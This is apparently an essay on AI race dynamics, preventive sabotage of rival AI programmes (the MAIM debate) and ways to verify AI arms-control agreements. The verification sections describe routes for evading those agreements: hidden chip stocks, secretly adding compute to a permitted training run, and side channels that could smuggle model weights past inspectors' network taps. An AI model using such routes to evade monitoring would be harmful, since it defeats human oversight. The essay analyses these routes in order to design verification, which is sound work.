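Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and players who were more willing to take risks in a separate test were no more likely to choose it. The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 later choices. The strongest effect was imitation. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. (This estimate is for players who were level and had just chosen Safe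 themselves.)

The effect of falling behind was weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would raise a 50% probability to 57%. This estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an analysis that left out the player's first move. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations, not causes, because a player's position results from both players' earlier choices.

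We cannot tell from the experiment whether information makes a race more dangerous, because every player saw the rival's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk, and there was no comparison group that could not. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the four models hurts everybody. Still, the imitation fits the idea that people respond to what a rival does. Imitation can also support restraint. In a simplified version of the game with a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move, which requires seeing that move.

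### What the rivals learn, and what the models leave out

Much of the disagreement between the models comes from differences in what the rivals learn. In the first two, rivals learn how capable the other is and then choose their level of safety once, without seeing the other's choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, they learn what the other is doing and can respond. Knowing a rival's strength may cause panic, but a firm that can see its rival's restraint can reward it. A count of a rival's chips mainly shows its strength, while a report that it has started or postponed a large training run comes closer to showing its conduct.

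The other main source of disagreement is the role of luck. Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. If followers can keep catching up within a year, a small lead is worth little and rivals have less reason to cut corners to get one. If the first company to automate its own research would gain a permanent lead, the race is highly decisive, and learning that the race is close would be dangerous. The first two models agree that complete ignorance is safest, but this finding has little practical use because a government can hardly keep its own companies from knowing how capable they are.

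The risk of disaster also depends on who can cause it. In the first model, only the winner can. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the risk rises when the loser's choices also count. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own care, which tempts it to take fewer precautions. Weak states also have a reason to take more, because their choices matter even if they lose, but this effect is weaker.

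None of the four models allows for false reports. When a firm in *Racing to Ruin* hears that its rival has stopped, the report is always true. Real intelligence is sometimes wrong, which makes strict retaliation fragile. Suppose two firms pace each other and would race forever after any report of cheating. If there is a 5% chance of a false report each quarter, the chance that they are still pacing after five years is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A firm could ignore the first report, but its rival might then cheat once, expecting no retaliation.

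False reports can also distort a single decision. In the first model, with enmity of 0.5 and a true gap of 0.4, a leader that wrongly believes the gap is 0.1 chooses safety of 0.2 instead of 0.8. This raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 80% and leaves both teams worse off. Someone who exaggerates a rival's progress to win a bigger budget may therefore endanger their own side.

One-sided spying is also missing, although it is what intelligence services try to achieve. Emery-Xu and colleagues name it as a subject for later work. The first model gives some idea of what might happen. Suppose the true gap is only 0.1, but the leader believes it is 0.4 and chooses safety of 0.8. The second team, which has a spy, knows the true gap and wins with safety of just under 0.7.

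| | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Second team's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the gap is 0.1 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Only the second team knows | 30% | 0.35 | 0.7 |

The second team wins the race because of its spy, and the race is much safer than if both teams knew the truth. Even the leader is better off despite losing, because it benefits from the winner's care. If the leader also had a spy, it would win and most probably cause a disaster. The example shows that one side can gain an advantage without making the race more dangerous, and that removing the advantage by informing the other side can do harm. This result depends on the leader's particular mistake, so it does not show that one-sided spying is safer in general.

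Finally, three of the four models have only two rivals, while several companies are competing to build advanced AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, which allows for more, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% with full information, e = 1 and μ = 2, because the two best of five teams are usually closer together. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for a common stopping date extends to more firms if everybody sees every stop at once. Trust is harder to extend, because a firm that is 90% sure that each of four rivals will stop, independently, can be only 66% sure that all four will, and the danger remains if even one carries on.

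## Using intelligence to threaten or sabotage a rival's programme

A state can use advance intelligence to improve its own AI programme or its defences, or to sabotage a rival's programme or threaten to. Sabotage and threats need much more reliable intelligence, because attacking a data centre over a false alarm could start a war, while repairing networks over one wastes some money but still makes the government a little safer.

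Suppose a rival's success would mean losing 50 units, and either repairing networks or launching an attack would prevent the loss. Repairing networks at a cost of 10 units is worthwhile if the rival's chance of success is above 20%. An attack that leads to losses of 40 units, mostly through retaliation, is worthwhile only if that chance is above 80%.

Unlike a defender, an attacker must also know how close the rival is, where the programme is vulnerable, and how soon the rival could repair the damage. Even a state with complete control of the air may not know where to strike. When the United States and its allies began bombing Iraq in January 1991, their target list contained two nuclear sites. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), UN inspectors later found more than twenty.

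### When states attack nuclear programmes

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models two states, one of which can try to build a bomb while the other watches. The programme advances partly by chance, and the observer sees its progress imperfectly. Unless they make a deal, the observer waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks.

Waiting can pay because some programmes fail unaided. Suppose that an attack costs the observer 20, a rival's bomb costs it 50, and the programme has a 50% chance of collapsing by itself. Attacking now costs 20. An observer that waits, and can recognise the last safe moment, has to attack only half the time and expects to lose 10. If there is a probability m that it misses that moment, its expected loss is

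0.5 × (20 × (1 − m) + 50 × m) = 10 + 15m,

which is below 20 as long as m is below two-thirds. Good intelligence about timing therefore makes the observer more patient, and some attacks never happen. Poor intelligence can lead to a surprise bomb or to a war against a programme that was going nowhere. Contrary to earlier studies, Bas and Coe find that preventive war depends more on the estimated time to completion than on whether a programme exists.

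A threat can also lead to a deal. In related work, Bas and Coe argue that states are most likely to reach a deal when a nuclear programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and continue its programme. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes that better intelligence, or a better ability to sabotage, may discourage one would-be nuclear state and encourage another.

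*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines the earlier decision whether to arm. If rivals can see that decision perfectly, there is peace, because a state that would gain a great deal of power by arming knows that its rivals would attack before it finished. Monteiro argues in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that preventive war over this kind of power shift requires uncertainty about whether the other state has decided to arm.

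A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A state can arm secretly at a cost of 5. It gains 50 if it succeeds and loses 20 if its rival attacks. The rival loses 50 if the state succeeds. It can prevent this by attacking, at a cost of 20, and always does so if it detects the arming. If the chance of detection is 70%, arming brings the state

0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 20 − 5 = −4.

It therefore doesn't arm, and the rival has no reason to attack. If the chance of detection is only 50%, the same sum comes to +10, so the state would arm if its rival attacked only on evidence. The rival knows this, so finding no evidence no longer reassures it. In equilibrium, the state arms 57% of the time, and a rival that has found no evidence still attacks two-thirds of the time. Of those attacks, 60% hit a state that has not armed.

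A smaller power shift can also prevent war. If the state gained 25 from arming instead of 50, arming would not be worthwhile even with a 50% chance of detection, and there would be no war. But an unarmed state is at greater risk when the attacker loses less by attacking. If the rival lost 10 by attacking instead of 20, it would be willing to attack at a 20% chance that the state was arming, and 80% of its attacks without evidence would hit an unarmed state. Similarly, in Debs and Monteiro's own model, states are more likely to wage preventive war against a state that isn't arming when such a war is more effective.

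### Iraq in 1981 and 2003

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was due to start up within months. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam Hussein wanted it for a nuclear weapon, and that attacking it once it was running would spread radioactive material over the city. He was right about what Saddam wanted, but it is less certain that the reactor offered a quick route to a weapon, since French technicians worked there and international inspectors visited. Many of the programmes covered in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were also officially peaceful and under international inspection when other states attacked them or planned to.

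The strike destroyed the reactor, but Iraq's nuclear effort continued. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concludes that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the attack and started a secret one because of it. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000. He was not always reliable, but the programme certainly grew a great deal. It turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and harder than using the reactor but much easier to hide. By 1991 Iraq was almost able to build a bomb. It lost the programme only because Saddam invaded Kuwait, was defeated and had to let inspectors in.

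Israel had acted on a largely correct belief. It gained some years but then faced a larger, mostly hidden programme. Whether the delay was worth that depends on how fast Iraq would have progressed with the reactor, which historians still dispute.

The discoveries of 1991 showed American analysts that they had missed most of a large Iraqi programme, and they became inclined to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its work well. This affected their joint estimate of October 2002, which stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear part. International inspectors returned in November and reported on 7 March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched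 the country afterwards, concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and had left some doubt about his weapons partly to deter Iran.

Debs and Monteiro use this war to illustrate their theory. Iraq could not easily prove that it had stopped its weapons programme, and American leaders expected a quick victory, so it took less suspicion for them to attack. Some historians think they would have invaded anyway for other reasons. If so, the theory explains less, and even a perfect report on Iraq's weapons would not have changed their decision.

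### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to treat advanced AI in the same way. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have little reason to try.

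"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter each other because each could retaliate after an attack. The analogy is limited because a nuclear power can wait until missiles are in the air, whereas a state under MAIM has to act on a forecast, before its rival has done anything to it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that starts with spying and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to threats against things unrelated to AI. They want states to make these steps clear in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They would also put large data centres far from cities and discourage states from fortifying them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences to keep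 both superpowers vulnerable. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

The proposal assumes that states can see what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most AI companies is fairly easy and that satellites would soon reveal a national superintelligence project in the desert. They recognise that states must distinguish such a project from a data centre that only serves customers, which they cannot do from satellite images. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections.

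Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals' AI progress is hard to observe. Counting chips and data centres misses new methods, which may matter just as much. Progress may also come in bursts too short for spies to report and governments to act on, and there are many laboratories to watch. Spying to get a warning is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal the technology, so it can raise tensions.

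Arnold worries about both false positives and false negatives. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a dash towards superintelligence, and attack. Or American agencies might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing, which could leave China dominant. If each side also fears that the other will attack by mistake, both have a reason to strike first.

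Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials. The example is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek had already published most of its method. A state that feared sabotage would not publish its method, and Arnold expects it to spread false information to make itself look further behind than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects, and military hackers need little encouragement to prepare attacks on them. In their view, a clear escalation ladder and some inspections would reduce the danger. They are probably right about the agencies. But an open policy of sabotage also gives a rival a reason to hide its work, and in Debs and Monteiro's model hidden arming leads to attacks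 without evidence. The ease of sabotage, which Hendrycks and Khoja count as an advantage, lowers the level of suspicion needed for an attack.

### How many alarms are true

False alarms matter most to a state that may attack because of them, and they can easily outnumber true alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose that 5% of the programmes a state observes are near a decisive threshold, and that the state correctly classifies 90% of those programmes and 90% of the rest. Of 200 programmes, 10 are near the threshold, and the alarm sounds for 9 of them. It also sounds for 19 of the other 190, so only 9 of the 28 alarms, or about 32%, are true.

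A threat deters a rival only if the rival believes that an alarm will lead to an attack. But if a state attacked after every alarm, about two in three of its attacks would hit a harmless programme. Its leaders would have good reason to hesitate, and a rival that can calculate the same odds may rely on that hesitation.

The threat must also leave a rival clearly safer if it holds back. With a single check it does, because a harmless programme has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm and a dangerous one has a 90% chance. But if the state checks every month and its errors are independent, a harmless programme has a 72% chance of setting off at least one alarm within a year (1 − 0.9¹²). A developer that expects to be a target whatever it does has little reason to hold back.

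If the state waited for a second, independent alarm before attacking, 81% of its targets would be dangerous, but it would miss 19% of the dangerous programmes and lose time. Two alarms are seldom independent, because both may rest on the same satellite images or the same source. For nine in ten single alarms to be true, the state would have to judge programmes correctly 99.4% of the time. The ladder helps because a 32% chance of danger can justify more spying or a diplomatic protest, even though it is a poor basis for bombing a data centre.

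### Where to draw the line

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The research institute would like to prevent superhuman AI altogether, so it does not object to MAIM's aim, but it thinks the proposal's greatest weakness is the lack of a red line that states can monitor. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors without people. He expects this stage to last for months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

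MIRI considers this line dangerously late. AI systems that write software by themselves are already close to doing AI research by themselves, and the last stage might go too fast for anyone to respond. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Developers can't reliably predict the abilities of their own next model, which can also improve after training, and a foreign government knows even less than they do.

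MIRI argues that relying on inspections is circular. States need inspections to know when a rival crosses the line, but they are supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening to attack any rival that crosses it. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because outsiders can see more at that stage. Everyone would then have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

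Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They add that a line needn't be precise. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because a company could automate its research without any outsider knowing, while everybody would notice a grid failure.

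If the last stage is short, waiting patiently, as Bas and Coe describe, becomes risky. In the earlier example, an observer with more than a two-thirds chance of missing the last safe moment did better to attack at once, even though half the programmes would have collapsed without an attack. A state facing a fast and hidden final stage of AI development would have the same reason to attack early, when its warnings are least reliable.

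### Whether sabotage would last

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would prevent a rival from succeeding. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version, so they might lose only some time. By MIRI's account, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that the essay's author has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which only slowed them down. He admits that this is a small sample, and war games mostly reflect what their players believe.

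Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to give up. Suppose a project costs 20 units and is worth 100 if it succeeds. It is worth starting unless the chance that sabotage will end it exceeds 80%. If the saboteur also inflicted 50 units of harm elsewhere whenever it struck, that threshold would fall to 53%. MIRI expects that states would add threats against things unrelated to AI because sabotage alone is too weak to deter, and that these threats would be more likely to lead to war.

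Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its research. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, it would also reveal its intentions, and others could prepare for worse. They think few states would carry on under such pressure. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that rivals will be deterred because their projects are certain to fail. Delay has some value, as it did for Israel after 1981, provided that the state causing it can use the time and keep watching the rival.

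Secrecy also makes sabotage less useful as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an act of sabotage, and that early attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. But a developer whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame its own engineers. To serve as a warning, an attack has to be recognisable as an attack, and then the rival can retaliate.

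### Whether leaders would strike

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, contains differing views on how likely preventive attacks are. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is the most worried. He writes that if a state believed a rival would soon be able to disable its nuclear weapons, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, even with incomplete information. The Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines and habits of restraint, but the balance in AI might change within weeks or months.

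The political scientist James Fearon thinks AGI would give no state a military advantage large enough to justify a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed rival. To escape nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. No AI could test such a plan beforehand, and the defender could respond with decoys or new ways to deliver its weapons.

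Karl Mueller of RAND points out that leaders act on what they believe, so war could break out even if Fearon is right about the weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise trace the incentive for preventive war to the belief that AGI would bring decisive power. They consider such a war particularly plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use that power to dominate others. Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He concedes that a government has little control over such claims, because companies exaggerate to attract investors.

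Mueller also thinks China might not want to stop an American project. It might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal the results and put them to use faster. Sabotage would then damage the programme its spies were copying. He thinks a large attack on a great power would be fairly easy to deter, because the attacker could expect a terrible response. Small, deniable attacks are harder to deter, though they probably do less damage.

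Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which no state knows how far along its rivals are. She argues that a faster race would be safer if rivals could follow each other's progress through published test results and the amount of compute they use. Brundage thinks that speed itself makes accidents and crises more likely. Kreps's argument also depends on rivals being willing to reveal this information, and a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide it.

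## Verification: knowledge that both sides agree to share

Secret intelligence helps only the side that holds it, and that side may lose its source once the rival finds out. If rivals instead agree to let each other check what they are building, both can hold back because each can see that the other is doing so. Governments have often wanted both kinds of knowledge in the same negotiation.

### The Washington Naval Conference

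In November 1921 the United States and the other naval powers met in Washington to end a battleship-building race. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed that Japan keep six tons of battleship for every ten that the United States and Britain each kept. Japan wanted seven. Meanwhile, a small American codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. On 28 November Tokyo told its delegates to press for seven, then try for six and a half, and as a last resort accept six in return for a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes held out for six, and in December Japan accepted it, with the freeze.

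The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons, so the difference between six and seven was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed. The codebreakers may not have been responsible for this reduction in Japan's allowance, because Hughes had announced his ratio in public, Britain supported him, and Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought his country could not afford a race. The telegram reduced Japan's allowance by 26,250 tons if Hughes would otherwise have settled for six and a half, but had no effect on the outcome if he would have held out anyway.

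The agreement itself was worth much more. Hughes had opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, finished or under construction, totaling about 846,000 tons. That is 16 times the tonnage the codebreakers may have won. He could make the offer because the others would scrap ships too, and everyone would be able to tell if they started building again. Battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreign naval attachés could watch. But the treaty had no inspectors, and observers on shore could not measure a ship's weight. Japan's Myōkō-class cruisers exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit by roughly a tenth.

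Yardley lost his job when the government closed his bureau in 1929, and in 1931 he published the story in *The American Black Chamber*. The book sold better in Japan than in the United States and embarrassed the Japanese foreign ministry. Japan tightened its communications security and moved its most important diplomatic messages to cipher machines, which it had already been developing. American codebreakers broke the first machine in 1936 and its successor, which they called Purple, in September 1940. At the end of 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty. Its navy had resented the ratio from the start, so the book was at most a minor cause, but it gave opponents of the treaty proof that the Americans had been reading Japan's secret messages during the negotiations.

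### Agreeing to be watched

Half a century later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other spy to verify arms limits. In May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Each side would use its own "national technical means" (satellites, radars and listening posts) to check that the other complied. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or impede it by deliberate concealment. The agreements did not specify what these means were, and the American government did not publicly admit to having photographic reconnaissance satellites until 1978.

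The negotiators limited what satellites could count, such as missile silos and the launch tubes on submarines. Both sides went on to fit each missile with several warheads, which satellites could not count, so the number of warheads multiplied while the number of launchers stayed within the limits.

The system worked well for large objects. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union claimed for years that it was for tracking spacecraft, then admitted the violation in 1989 and tore down the unfinished building. The United States had years to argue its case because the radar was useless until it was complete.

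For smaller objects, the two sides had to let inspectors in. Under a 1987 treaty banning their medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. The factory still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so the treaty let the Americans X-ray missile canisters as they left. The rules limited the X-ray images to show the type of missile but not its design. Even so, in 1990 the Soviets sent out several missiles without an X-ray because they disagreed with the Americans about how to operate the machine.

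### The transparency trade-off

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give a general account of such disputes in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but whatever it reveals may also help the other side attack. If catching cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, the two sides will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the services that protected Saddam Hussein. American and British aircraft had bombed some of those services' buildings the month before.

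Suppose an agreement would save a state 20 units of military spending but requires a 60% chance of catching any cheating. The chance of catching it equals the share of the state's sites that inspectors see, so they must see six-tenths of them. Each tenth they see reveals information useful to an attacker, a loss of security equivalent to 4 units of spending. The total loss would be 24, which is more than the agreement saves, so the state refuses. If a method of inspection revealed half as much, the loss would fall to 12 and the agreement would be worth 8. Much of the research on verifying AI agreements aims to reduce this loss.

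Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the idea to AI in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. They consider whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Warships are easy to tell from cargo ships. Nuclear power is harder to tell from a weapons programme, but it is confined to a few special sites, so an inspector in a power station learns little about the country's army. AI has both problems. The same model can plan deliveries or air raids, and companies and armed forces use it for many other things. An inspector in a data centre might learn how its models work, who its customers are and what the armed forces do there. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control, and they consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency fundamentally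 flawed.

Their argument is strong against rules on what a model may do, because inspectors could hardly check those without seeing the model and how it is used. To check a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors would only need to know how many chips a site has and whether they are working on one large job, not what the model has learned. Sharing even this information is risky, because a verified list of data centres would also be useful to a state planning sabotage.

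Vaynman and Volpe would rather have the leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware or giving it technical markers. They point to long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers deployed in much the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos and the space rockets on open launch pads, so they were easy to tell apart in satellite images. But the superpowers built silos to protect their missiles, and would have built them without any agreement. A state gains no such protection from marking its military AI, and it can copy an unmarked model in minutes.

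### How many hidden chips are too many

Breakout time is the time that a state which breaks an agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. For a limit on training runs, it is

breakout time = forbidden FLOP ÷ (hidden chips × speed × utilisation).

Suppose an agreement forbids runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and a state has hidden 50,000 H100-equivalents that reach 40% of their peak speed. It needs

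10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 5 million seconds,

or about 58 days. With 5,000 chips it needs about 580 days.

The other parties can tolerate a hidden stock of chips if its breakout time is longer than the time they need to detect the run and respond. Breakout takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so the largest tolerable stock is about 2.9 million divided by the number of days needed to detect and respond. The last two columns of the table show what happens a year later if better methods have cut the compute needed for the same model to a third or a tenth.

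| Time to detect and respond | Tolerable stock now | A year later, needs cut to a third | A year later, needs cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 32,000 | 9,600 |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 11,000 | 3,200 |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 5,400 | 1,600 |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 2,600 | 790 |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 1,300 | 400 |

Governments can tolerate 16,000 hidden chips if inspectors visit every three months and a response takes another three months. Governments often respond more slowly. The United States took about two years to act on its suspicions about Megaspeed, and a delay that long would reduce the tolerable number to 4,000.

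A small stock of chips is harder to find than a large one, but a cheat has to hide it for longer because training takes longer on fewer chips. Suppose the other side has a 30% chance each month of finding a site with 50,000 chips and a 10% chance of finding one with 5,000. If a training run takes 1.9 months at the large site and 19 months at the small one, the other side would find the large site before the run ends about half the time (1 − 0.7^1.9) and the small one 86% of the time (1 − 0.9^19). The large site is also visible for many months during construction. A state that already has the building and the chips when it signs the agreement avoids that risk, so the most dangerous stock may be one that nobody recorded beforehand.

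Falling compute needs make verification harder. If the compute needed to train a given model fell tenfold each year, a cheat with 5,000 chips would do best to wait about 205 days for better methods and then train for about 159. It would have the model in a year, instead of the 19 months it would take by starting at once. By then, 3,200 chips could train the model in 90 days, and the "Sandkyan" smugglers may have handled about that many. A FLOP limit therefore has to fall every year to keep the same capability out of reach. An agreement to slow research on new methods would help, but research needs far fewer chips than a large training run and is much harder to detect.

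### Counting the chips

To begin chip accounting, each side would declare which chips it owns and where they are. Inspectors would then compare the declarations with the makers' sales records, which is easier because few companies can make the most advanced chips or the memory they need. Inspectors could also collect random samples of serial numbers, which outsiders cannot do, and look for gaps.

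The accounts would have to be very accurate. If a country declares a million H100-equivalents and the count is wrong by 2%, 20,000 chips could be missing, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days. SpaceXAI is an American company that outsiders know fairly well, yet the gap between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate for it is 149,000 H100-equivalents, enough to do the same run in 19 days. Inspectors with access to the company's records would do much better, but they would still have to trust its account of which chips broke or were resold. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at plants that separate plutonium by the tonne, where a measurement error of 1% can exceed the amount needed for a bomb, so they also rely on cameras and seals.

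Counting the declared chips doesn't show what they are being used for. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could later check whether the records from a sample of chips match the developer's account of its training runs. But a state that makes its own chips could build some that keep false records.

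### Watching the cables

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes a way to verify compliance without trusting the chips. Inspectors would install network taps, devices that read the traffic on cables between the chips and to the outside world. Software could use this traffic to check that the site runs only approved models and conducts no unreported training, without passing the contents to the other government. If this worked, it would reduce the loss of security in Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

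The owner might try to send data around the taps. Engineers call such unintended routes side channels. Ordinary memory chips can transmit 100,000 bits a second by radio through 15 centimetres of concrete, and sound has carried 17 million bits a second through six centimetres of steel. Power cables and cooling water conduct signals too. MIRI's essay does not try to close all these routes completely. It aims to reduce them to a few thousand bits a second, at which rate large transfers take too long to be useful. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each comes to 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits. At 5,000 bits a second, smuggling it out would take

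5.6 × 10¹¹ ÷ 5,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about three and a half years.

Inspectors can bring a channel down to such rates by surrounding the racks with metal and adding noise. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate of any channel:

bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power).

A radio band a billion hertz wide can carry at most a billion bits a second when the signal is as strong as the noise. If the noise is about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal, the maximum falls to 1,000 bits a second.

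The inspectors also have an advantage over defenders in ordinary computer security, who must stop every attack, because they need to catch the owner only once. If 5% of the servers contain hidden equipment that the inspectors would recognise, opening a random sample of 59 gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one of those servers (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). If the owner has altered only one server in a thousand, a sample of that size will include no altered servers 94% of the time.

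MIRI's author expects the parts to cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored chips, but bases this on three weeks of research. The author is also unsure whether even dismantling a server would expose the best-hidden devices. The plan needs guards, cameras and unannounced inspections, which the host government would have to accept. A link carrying 5,000 bits a second, or about 600 characters of text, is far too slow for training across sites but fast enough to carry written answers from a model, so the method seems better suited to checking training than to checking for secret use. The method cannot find undeclared data centres.

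### What a compute threshold leaves out

Existing laws also use training compute to decide which models to cover. California's 2025 frontier AI law applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risks. Such thresholds are easy to write and would be easy to build an agreement on, but training compute is only a rough measure of danger. DeepSeek-V3's training run used only about a thirtieth of California's threshold, and a state with 5,000 hidden H100-equivalents could complete a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in 19 days. A smaller run can also produce a better model than a larger one, as GPT-5's probably did.

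A developer could also stay below a limit by distilling a rival's model, or by using more compute when a smaller model answers. It could also break the limit gradually, by training a permitted model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then adding the last tenth in secret. The secret part would take only 58 days on 5,000 chips.

Lowering the threshold closes some of these gaps but makes the count harder. With a response time of 180 days, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP reduces the tolerable stock from 16,000 chips to 1,600, and a threshold of 10²⁴ reduces it to 160, which would fit in a large room. A limit on the number of chips in one place would avoid some of the arguments about FLOP, but it would also restrict companies that only serve models to customers.

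### Outside evaluators in the laboratories

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to help develop such tools. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the signatories concede that the technical and governance tools for slowing down together do not exist yet. The statement had more than 1,300 signatures by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

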